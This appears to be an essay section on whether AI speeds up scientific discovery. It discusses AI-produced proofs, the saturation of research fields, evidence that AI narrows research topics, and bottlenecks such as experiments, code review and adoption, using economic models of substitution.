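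The autumn proofs have created new work as well as finishing old work. Alman and Vassilevska Williams list several directions that the faster algorithms open up. Four other papers in OpenAI's October release cite its partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, and its paper on a version of the 1970 problem for fractions depends on two other new results from the release. AI systems are evidently already building on one another's discoveries. Over the past century and a half, mathematicians have written hundreds of papers and books on what would follow if the Riemann hypothesis were true, and Alpöge's proof established many of those conditional results in a day.

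It is less clear whether the proof will also supply new ideas. Tao said in March that people prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected a proof to require a new kind of mathematics or a connection between seemingly unrelated areas. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the proof, but it reached more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Other AI systems can use the theorem without understanding the proof, but no one can apply a new method from the proof to other problems until someone extracts it.

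The expert group that advised OpenAI on its October release called the release "the beginning, not the completion, of the process of human understanding", according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). If good new questions come from understanding, people could become a bottleneck in mathematics even while AI answers old questions faster. Tao is more hopeful, and in an interview that Willison quotes, he expects a "big mathematics" in which large groups of people do the creative parts of a project and machines do most of the technical work.

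New questions in mathematics also do not lead directly to new technology. Leech and colleagues see no practical use for October's partial Riemann result, because the computer programs that would benefit already have fast alternatives that almost never fail. Mathematics could therefore keep producing important theorems indefinitely while adding little to what engineers can build, or a single theorem could matter a great deal, and we can't predict which from the number of solved problems.

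## Does AI open new fields of research or crowd into known ones?

Most automated searches have explored fields that people had already opened, such as crystals, known drug targets and lists of unsolved problems. Such a field can run out of discoveries while plenty remain elsewhere (local saturation). General saturation means that every field is near its limit and researchers can no longer open worthwhile new ones.

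The Scholarly Kitchen's *What Happens If Science Becomes a Low Yield Activity* (2011) describes the search for planets as one of several finite fields with few easy discoveries left, where new finds keep getting smaller. But Ekers, in *Big and Small*, sees a continual stream of discoveries in astronomy as a whole and credits better technology.

Suppose researchers have 100 open fields with 1,000 useful discoveries left in each, and open two more of the same size every year. If they make 2,000 discoveries a year, the supply never shrinks. Now suppose AI makes discovery within fields ten times as fast but doesn't help open new ones. The supply runs out after about five and a half years, and the pace drops from 20,000 discoveries a year back to 2,000. Many people would conclude that technology had run out, even though two new fields were still opening every year. If AI also opened fields ten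 times as fast, the pace would stay at 20,000.

### How structural biology restarted

Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Cryo-electron microscopy had been in development since the 1970s, and in the 2010s better detectors and image processing let them use it to see molecules in near-atomic detail. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) tracked the ideas that followed by counting nouns in papers. They counted a noun as an idea if at least ten papers used it in each of two consecutive years, and as dead if it then fell below that standard for three years.

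The number of new ideas surged as cryo-electron microscopes improved, but it was already falling when *Nature Methods* named cryo-electron microscopy its method of the year in late 2015. The number of active ideas grew more slowly and then began to fall. In late 2018, DeepMind first entered AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, in a prediction contest. The number of active ideas started growing again after AlphaFold's release.

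Far fewer new ideas appeared after AlphaFold. Lu and colleagues think it mostly revived old ones, because it gave biologists protein structures that even the new microscopes could not, which let them return to questions they had nearly abandoned. If so, the field had run short of questions it could answer with its existing tools, and a better tool was enough to restart it.

Nouns are a crude measure of ideas, and the timing alone doesn't prove that AlphaFold caused the revival. Work by Hill and Stein, summarised by Bazzichi and colleagues, provides better evidence that AI drew scientists towards neglected subjects in this case. After AlphaFold2 was released, basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unknown, relative to proteins whose structures were already known.

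### Do scientists who use AI cover less ground?

The largest study of the question suggests that AI narrows the focus of research. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI and found about 311,000. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations.

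The researchers measured the range of topics with software that places each paper in a 768-dimensional space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same discipline and measured how far the most distant paper in each sample lay from the sample's centre. Over 1,000 repetitions, the median distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers. The AI papers were also more clustered, and covered a narrower range of topics in over 70% of more than 200 subfields.

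The 4.63% is the gap in range between AI papers and other papers, not the share of topics that science lost. AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, and the rest still covered the wider range. The comparison also used samples of equal size, so it doesn't account for any increase in the number of papers. If AI lets scientists write three times as many papers, those papers could cover a wider range in total even if each thousand covers a slightly narrower one.

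But AI probably doesn't triple a scientist's output. Hao and colleagues also compared scientists who started using AI in their third year with others who had published at a similar rate until then. By the tenth year, the AI users were publishing only 9.6% more papers a year. Most of the threefold difference in output may therefore come from which scientists choose to use AI.

Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same AI paper cite one another 22% less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. They interpret this as a sign of "lonely crowds" of researchers around popular topics, often duplicating one another's work. But the papers that cite an AI paper also range 3.46% further from it. An AI paper that introduces a useful tool could produce both results, because scientists in unrelated fields would cite it but have no reason to cite one another.

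### Do AI agents think of a narrower range of ideas?

These papers all had human authors, who mostly used older forms of AI. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, tested AI systems that propose the research themselves. They gave the systems sets of five related papers, asked for a new idea each time, and collected 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas. They used five language models and five ways of organising the work, from a single request to a tournament between competing hypotheses.

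| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citation score (for AI ideas, the score of similar papers) | 0.387 | 0.492 |

AI ideas were more similar to each other than human papers were in 11 of the 12 disciplines, all except mathematics. About 90% of the AI ideas included a method that was not in the starting papers, but only 10.5% involved a new question. Most human papers also address existing questions, so the 10.5% figure is hard to interpret without the same count for human papers.

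The design probably exaggerates how closely AI ideas follow earlier work. An idea based on five papers tends to fall somewhere between them. The human papers used for comparison only had to cite one of the five, perhaps in passing, so they could be about something quite different.

Four of the five language models were also small, and the fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, is several generations behind the best models of December 2026. But GPT-5.4's ideas were the least varied, so better models alone may not solve the problem.

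Instructions made a large difference to how far ideas lay from the starting papers. When agents in one system were told to be "very innovative and unlike anything seen before", the distance was 0.382, almost as large as for the human papers. But the agents had moved away from the literature in similar directions, so their ideas were even more alike than the average AI ideas. Their ideas also covered fewer of the next year's keywords.

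### Would fully automated research be narrower still?

The answer depends on why research narrows, and one possible cause is a shortage of data. Hao and colleagues found that scientists use AI more in topics where papers often mention data, and that the correlation rose from 0.24 in the era of early machine learning to 0.43 in the era of large language models. A topic's funding and earlier citations had almost no correlation with AI use. AI papers probably mention data more often anyway, which would inflate the correlation. Hao and colleagues also found that AI papers covered a narrower range even among topics with similar amounts of data, so data can't be the whole explanation.

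To the extent that data are the cause, the narrowing should ease once AI systems can operate instruments and collect their own data. Automated research would then spread into neglected topics about as fast as it could run experiments on them.

Career incentives could also be responsible. Scientists who use AI become project leaders 1.37 years earlier, which is a good reason to choose a topic that suits AI even if the field would gain more from another. Computer science shows how strongly researchers can converge on the same topics. Lu and colleagues studied 7.2 million computer-science papers and measured how unequally attention was divided among keywords, on a scale where 0 means equally. The figure had been stable for decades, but it rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was introduced in 2017. *Behind the Paper Explosion*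 (2026) attributes 70.5% of the growth in computer-science preprints since 2010–2012 to categories related to AI.

Lu and colleagues also report that 54% of 918,862 moves between AI, computer systems and theory ended in AI. Even equal numbers of moves into and out of AI would have made the share 50% if nobody had moved between systems and theory. But the other 46% includes every move out of AI, so at least 70,000 more moves went into AI than out of it.

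They argue that this crowding uses up ideas. After each breakthrough, the number of active ideas in computer science rose to a new high and later fell below their fitted curve. The fall was steeper after the Transformer than after AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system. They see early signs of another fall after large language models, but this evidence is weak because they count a noun as an active idea only if enough papers use it again the following year, and the data end in 2025. Even if the pattern is real, it looks like repeated local saturation, since each breakthrough raised the number of ideas the field could support.

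Li, Lin and Wu (2024), in *AI speeds up science, but scientists should guide its direction*, also blame the way people organise science. Among 41 million papers from 1965 to 2020, the share that combined sources in unusual ways rose from 35% to 55%, while the share of disruptive papers fell. They think large teams and funders now favour solving known problems over conceiving new ideas, and that adding AI without changing this would speed up the decline in disruptive work.

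AI researchers don't need promotions, so their owners could assign some of them to unpopular subjects. But the owners may be competing too. In the model by Bazzichi and colleagues, competition can push heavily automated firms back towards safe combinations of ideas. Knowledge can still grow faster, since the smaller advances come more often. In some cases in the model, society would gain if firms were more ambitious, so a government or a charity might have to pay for the search for new fields.

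The most worrying possibility for automated research is that the models themselves are making research narrower. Castellacci and colleagues cite evidence that leading models from four companies tend to make the same mistakes in chemistry and physics, with correlations above 0.8, apparently because they learned from much of the same text. Papers written with AI then become training data for later models, which could make those models more alike. If the models are the main cause, replacing the remaining human researchers with AI would narrow research further, and running more copies of the models would not help.

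Using several models would make AI ideas somewhat more varied. In Tang and Yang's experiment, the average distance between ideas from different models was 0.570, compared with 0.554 for AI ideas overall, which closes about a third of the gap with human papers.

### Joining distant fields

AI could also open fields by connecting subjects that no one person has time to master, because the burden of knowledge is much lighter for AI. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 found relevant work researchers had not known about in other languages, and pointed them to similar structures in other fields.

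The best-documented example is in geometry. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2n pairs, and Erdős found a version that does slightly better. He conjectured that the number of pairs could not grow as fast as n raised to any fixed power greater than 1, and most experts came to agree. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. The mathematician Will Sawin then refined the new arrangements, which give at least about n^1.014 pairs for arbitrarily large n.

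The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* puts the gain at about 1% more pairs each time the number of points doubles. The proven upper limit is still far higher, at roughly n^(4/3) pairs for n points, and has barely changed since 1984.

The method matters more than the size of the gain. Erdős's grid comes from a simple extension of the whole numbers. The model used far more complicated extensions from algebraic number theory, whose symmetries produce many more pairs. It made these extensions more complicated, without limit, as the number of points grew.

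Alon, Bloom and colleagues explain in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* that most of the ingredients of the disproof already existed. Number theorists had known about the extensions it uses for decades and had used them to design codes and pack spheres. Looking there for a counterexample was not entirely new either. People could probably have found the disproof themselves, but they believed the conjecture, so few were looking for one. AI can clearly connect distant subjects, but this result isn't yet an example of a connection that people couldn't have found.

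One connection does not make a new field, either. Thomas Bloom, one of the mathematicians who examined the proof, expects number theorists to look closely at other problems in geometry. If they solve several, AI will have helped to open a productive area of research as well as solving one famous problem.

More capable AI might make such connections more often. Bazzichi and colleagues describe models by the economist Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI encourages scientists to fill gaps in familiar areas, and only highly capable AI encourages them to work beyond those areas. If Gans is right, studies of older AI systems could be misleading about the effects of later ones.

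### How to tell local from general saturation

Returns to research effort, r, would fall within established fields whether discoverable technology was running out or just getting steadily harder to find. Researchers would have to look at new fields, and at how old ones respond to change, to tell which was happening.

| Evidence | Local saturation | General saturation |
|---|---|---|
| Returns in established fields | Falling in some | Falling in nearly all |
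| Early returns in new fields | As high as older fields gave when they were new | Poor, however researchers choose the field |
| Better instruments or theories | Restart some stalled fields | Make little difference |
| Moving researchers to neglected topics | Produces more discoveries | Produces few |

Someone could test the last row directly by giving two groups of AI agents the same budget, letting one choose its topics and assigning the other neglected ones. If the second group made more useful discoveries, crowding would be part of the problem, and spreading the agents out would help immediately.

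Research has become harder even as new fields have opened. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell 41-fold across the whole US economy, including computing and genetic engineering, which barely existed in the 1930s. This is evidence that research is getting harder across the economy, but it doesn't show that new fields are running out.

That supply is hard to measure because people usually name a field only after it has produced something. As with exploratory engineering, failed attempts leave little record, so funders would have to record each attempt in advance to estimate how often they succeed.

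New fields can also be slow to produce results. Cryo-electron microscopy took about four decades to reach near-atomic detail. If AI used up the known fields in five years and the next important instrument still took decades to develop, it would be easy in the meantime to conclude wrongly that nothing was left to discover.

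## Can experiments, testing and adoption keep pace with cheap ideas?

A field with plenty of good ideas can still progress slowly, because people have to test the ideas and put them to use. Suppose a laboratory has 40 ideas a year, tests 20 and finds that five work. AI then raises the number of ideas to 4,000 a year, of about the same quality. The laboratory still tests 20 and makes five discoveries. If research effort has also risen a hundredfold, research productivity has fallen by a factor of a hundred, even though discoveries are no harder to make.

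An observer could distinguish this from a fishing-out effect by counting how many of the 20 tested ideas work. The number would fall below five if good ideas were running out, but would stay at five while untested ideas accumulated if the laboratory were simply too small.

### When AI does 80% of the work instantly

Imagine a project that takes 100 weeks, of which reading, planning, analysis and writing take 80 and experiments take 20. If AI does the first 80 weeks' work instantly, the project takes 20 weeks, so research goes five times as fast. Computer scientists know the general rule as Amdahl's law:

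speed-up = 1 ÷ (share left unchanged + share sped up ÷ how many times faster it gets)

If AI does its 80% of the work ten times as fast, rather than instantly, the whole project goes about 3.6 times as fast. If AI is a hundred times as fast, the project goes about 4.8 times as fast. Speeding up AI further would then hardly help, but faster experiments would help much more than before. Halving the time they take would have shortened the original project by a tenth, and would now shorten it by almost half.

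Money can solve only part of this problem. With a second laboratory, the team could run two projects at once, but each would still take 20 weeks. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, the team must run them one at a time, however many laboratories it owns.

The calculation also assumes that AI saves time without making experiments more likely to succeed. Agrawal and colleagues divide research into four stages (choosing a question, finding an idea, designing a candidate and testing it) and multiply the productivity of the stages together. In their model, a tool that makes each test ten times as likely to succeed lets the same laboratory make ten times as many discoveries. Better choices could therefore be worth far more than faster design, as in drug development.

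Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a search for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford, chose two candidates, and an AI system called Co-Scientist chose three. Two of the AI's candidates worked in tests on human liver cells, while neither of Peltz's did. Five drugs are far too few to estimate a hit rate, and the company that built the system chose the example, but choosing better candidates in this way would relieve a bottleneck in testing.

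### How well can one input replace another?

Economists describe the strength of a bottleneck with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers can replace one input with another. It is the percentage by which they increase their use of one input relative to another when its relative price falls by 1%. At zero, they need the inputs in fixed proportions. If a cake takes two eggs, a baker with only two eggs can't make a second cake, however much flour there is. Between zero and 1, more flour increases output, but only up to a limit.

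The table shows what happens if two inputs start out equally important, one becomes unlimited and the other stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with an unlimited supply of one input |
|---|---|
| 0 | no change |
| 0.25 | 1.26 times as much |
| 0.5 | 2 times as much |
| 0.8 | 16 times as much |
| 1 or more | unlimited |

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones applies this idea to research. He considers a team with a fixed budget. When AI makes some tasks nearly free, the team can move money to the others. In the 80% case, if every task initially cost the same, the team could spend its whole budget on the remaining fifth and do five times as much of each of those tasks. With an elasticity of zero, research would go five times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.5, abundant AI work would also make up for some of the scarce work, and research would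 go 25 times as fast.

In his main examples, Jones assumes that two-thirds of research spending goes to people and one-third to machines and other inputs. The next table gives the results of his formula if machines become infinitely good at every task they perform.

| Share of human tasks that machines take over | Speed-up, elasticity 0 | Speed-up, elasticity 0.25 | Speed-up, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
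| None | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 3 | 4.3 | 9 |
| 90% | 15 | 37 | 225 |
| 99% | 150 | about 800 | 22,500 |

In this model, the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. With an elasticity of 0.5, machines must take over slightly more than half of the human tasks before a tenfold speed-up is possible, however productive they become. Once they take over 80%, they need to become only about ten times as productive as they were to achieve that speed-up.

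Even these limits are generous, because Jones's "machines" include microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings. If AI took over no human tasks but became infinitely productive at half the tasks machines already do, research would go only 1.44 times as fast.

Jones bases the value of 0.5 partly on an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, which he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. That study compared teams with different people, so its relevance to AI is indirect. He also points out that his computer takes a minute to do a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. This shows that a narrow tool has limited benefits. It is weaker evidence about a system that could also choose the question and interpret the result, which in his model would count as taking over more tasks.

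A tenfold speed-up is a very high standard. Jones calculates that if AI raised productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards would be about 50 times as high after 150 years, compared with about 15 times at the old rate.

### Weak links in the economy

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones uses the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back everything else. He notes that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive, because they still have to decide what to calculate. He thinks AI could well raise economic growth, but argues that most weak links would have to be automated first.

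Software makes up about 2% of the US economy. According to Princeton's notes on a 2026 talk by Jones and his colleague Christopher Tonetti, unlimited software would therefore make the country only about 2% richer. For larger shares of the economy, the result depends heavily on the elasticity:

output compared with before = (1 − share made unlimited)^(−elasticity ÷ (1 − elasticity))

With an elasticity of 0.5, an unlimited supply of tasks that make up a third of the economy would raise output by 50%, the figure that Agrawal and colleagues cite from Jones for all cognitive work. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports another of Jones's examples, in which cognitive work makes up half of the economy's inputs and output rises by only 19%. An elasticity of 0.2 would give that result, while 0.5 would double output. These estimates are less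 precise than they appear because they depend heavily on the elasticity, which nobody has measured well for AI.

These simple calculations leave out any new technology that the extra thinking might produce. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) includes it in a model where AI gradually takes over both production and research. According to Agrawal and colleagues, output in that model is only 4% above its previous path after 20 years and 19% above it after 40. Jones and Tonetti describe their numbers as very preliminary.

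Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that Jones and Tonetti assume automation will come too slowly. Their fastest scenario has the economy growing by 13% a year in 2040, while the blogger expects at least 30%. Both sides can agree that unautomated tasks limit growth but disagree about how long those tasks will stay unautomated. The historical data that Jones and Tonetti use cannot settle this, because earlier machines never took over most thinking.

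### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the first direct evidence on bottlenecks in science. The team, from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, listed more than 2,600 specialised AI models and surveyed 637 scientists. The scientists said that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

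Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that 44% of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection, in the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Among those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

Saving seven hours a week is useful, but it would not transform science. Someone who can do a 40-hour week's work in 33 hours can do about 21% more, provided that nothing else limits their work. A growing backlog of untested ideas suggests that something else often does, but this evidence is weaker than it looks, because scientists had more ideas than they could test long before AI, and a backlog also grows when AI supplies bad ideas. The survey recruited people through online panels, which may have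 attracted frequent AI users, and it didn't measure how many discoveries respondents made.

OpenAI's researchers found that scientists mostly use AI for work outside the laboratory. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Of those surveyed, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but such optimism is to be expected from people who had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers.

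### More code, but not many more products

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks unrelated to slow chemistry. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, ending with agents that work on their own.

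| Measure of work | Level after adopting AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

AI may use more lines of code than a person would for the same job, so commits are probably a better starting point. Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it. At that value, even unlimited code would bring limited gains while people still had to review it and prepare it for release.

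Another study found that even less of the gain in code carried through to finished products. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) examined records from 718 firms. AI agents raised the amount of code by 20% to 30%, depending on the measure, but the number of completed tasks and projects did not rise significantly. Code reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers asked for changes more often.

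*Queue & AI* (2026) describes how faster work at one stage can create long queues at the next. A standard formula shows how suddenly delays can grow. Suppose reviewers can handle ten code changes a day and the changes arrive at random. If eight arrive on an average day, each takes about half a day to get through review. If 9.5 arrive, a 19% increase, each takes about two days, four times as long. At 11 a day, the queue grows without end.

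Companies may also struggle to find more reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) cites earlier research that found the extra code left maintenance to a shrinking pool of experienced reviewers. If that is common, a company could not quickly clear its review queue by hiring beginners.

Adoption is slower still. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in three of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find good ones. The study doesn't separate these explanations, and it excludes software that companies write for themselves.

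The software evidence covers tools from 2022 to early 2026, and AI could take over reviewing code as well as writing it. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that the researchers expect better AI to ease these bottlenecks. Still, their results show that even software developers, who don't have to recruit patients or grow crystals, can have trouble turning work that takes little effort to produce into finished products.

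### Can intelligence find a way around?

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asks how much extra intelligence helps with a task when other things it needs are scarce. The limits he lists are slow experiments, missing data, the complexity of some systems, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects these to hold AI back at first, but thinks it would gradually find ways around many of them. In a passage quoted by Agrawal and colleagues, he predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten.

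That is roughly a tenfold speed-up, so on Benjamin Jones's usual assumptions AI would have to take over more than half of human researchers' work, including some in laboratories and clinics. Agrawal and colleagues also warn that AI company heads may be too optimistic, partly because optimism helps them raise money. But Amodei's argument allows for important bottlenecks, and depends on AI being able to reduce the number of slow steps.

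Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, are less confident about how fast that would happen. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think changes in people and organisations will set the pace. An organisation may have to retrain its staff, rewrite its rules and decide who is responsible for mistakes before it can use a better system. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose answers computers can check and its performance on more open-ended tasks.

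The essay *Could AI slow science?* adds that a tool can help individual scientists without helping science as a whole. If every scientist submits twice as many papers and the number of reviewers stays the same, each scientist may gain an advantage while good work takes longer to get through review. This isn't inevitable, since AI could also help with reviewing.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments, physical labour and equipment would slow research down, but give several reasons for still expecting a century of progress in a decade. One is that the average speed across fields matters, not the speed of the slowest. Even with no progress in medicine or particle physics, enough progress in mathematics, computing and computational biology could make up the difference.

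Suppose half the economy's technologies become 100 times better and the other half don't improve. The ordinary average rises about 50-fold. But if neither half can easily replace the other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output only about doubles. The ordinary average may be a fair guide to how many new capabilities, including dangerous ones, society would have to deal with. It's a poor guide to living standards, because people with much better computers still need food, houses and medical care.

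MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that AI could replace many experiments with simulations and learn more from existing data. This would help most where researchers already understand the underlying physics. Elsewhere, they would still need experiments to check the simulations. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes biomedical tests as slow, costly and only partly informative. A simulation trained on those tests would have many of the same gaps.

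Better-designed experiments are a more promising reply. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine AI spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on planning the most useful ones. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 hypotheses is true, all are equally likely, and each experiment takes a month. Testing them one at a time would take about 500 months on average. If each experiment could rule out half of the remaining hypotheses, ten experiments would be enough, making the search about 50 times as fast. But no amount of extra thought could guarantee an answer with fewer than ten yes-or-no results, and real experiments rarely divide the possibilities so neatly.

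Finally, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to move into experimental work, perhaps directed by AI scientists, until robots can take over. Self-driving laboratories already do some of this work. But James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that they can automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that animal experiments are much harder. These laboratories can also be too expensive for many researchers. In time, abundant AI engineers could make the robots better and cheaper.

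Together, these replies make a large speed-up plausible. They are less convincing as support for how MacAskill and Moorhouse account for bottlenecks, which is to require ten times as much AI research effort. If the elasticity is below 1, extra thinking beyond some point cannot compensate for missing experiments. Robots, laboratories and better tests would have to supply the rest of the speed-up.

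### Which delays could AI remove?

Some delays come from nature and others from how people organise their work. The table separates the main ones.

| Cause of delay | Type of limit | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Cells, animals and patients take time to respond | Physical | Avoid some tests through simulation or earlier signs of success |
| Laboratories and instruments are scarce | Physical, but money can reduce it | Design cheaper equipment and robots to run it |
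| People have to check AI's work | Human labour | Do most of the checking where clear rules exist |
| Regulators, funders and journals decide slowly | Institutional | Prepare and review evidence, if people change the procedures |
| Customers and organisations are slow to adopt | Institutional and personal | Make products easier to use and help retrain staff |

The categories overlap. A clinical trial has to last long enough for doctors to see whether patients improve, but companies also lose time between trials. AI could shorten those gaps without changing how quickly a disease progresses. Google DeepMind says that even an automated laboratory has to wait for cells to grow and reactions to finish. It also recommends that governments open more public laboratories to outside researchers, which would reduce queues without any new technology.

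Institutional limits are easier to remove in principle, but AI may not be able to remove them by itself. A regulator could let AI assess an application in an hour, which would cut some of the waiting, or it could decide that public trust requires a slower review by people. Some delays protect patients or give the public time to object, so removing every delay that AI could eliminate would not necessarily be an improvement.

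### Slow tests and the number of discoveries left

None of these delays changes how much there is to discover. Suppose the laboratory that makes five discoveries a year works in a field with 500 left, and a quarter of its tests keep succeeding until none remain. It will finish in 100 years. If the field has 5,000 left, the laboratory will take 1,000 years, but its discovery and success rates will be the same for the first 100 years as in the smaller field.

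If robots let the laboratory run 100 times as many tests, it makes 500 discoveries a year and finishes the smaller field in one year and the larger one in ten. The difference between the fields, which would have taken a century to appear, is obvious by the second year. Removing a bottleneck can therefore reveal a limit that was already there, and people could easily blame the robots for "using up" the field.

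If testing in a field stayed slow, untested ideas would keep piling up. If testing later became much faster, researchers could work through decades of those ideas in a few years. The burst of discoveries would look like a leap in AI's abilities even if the AI had not changed.
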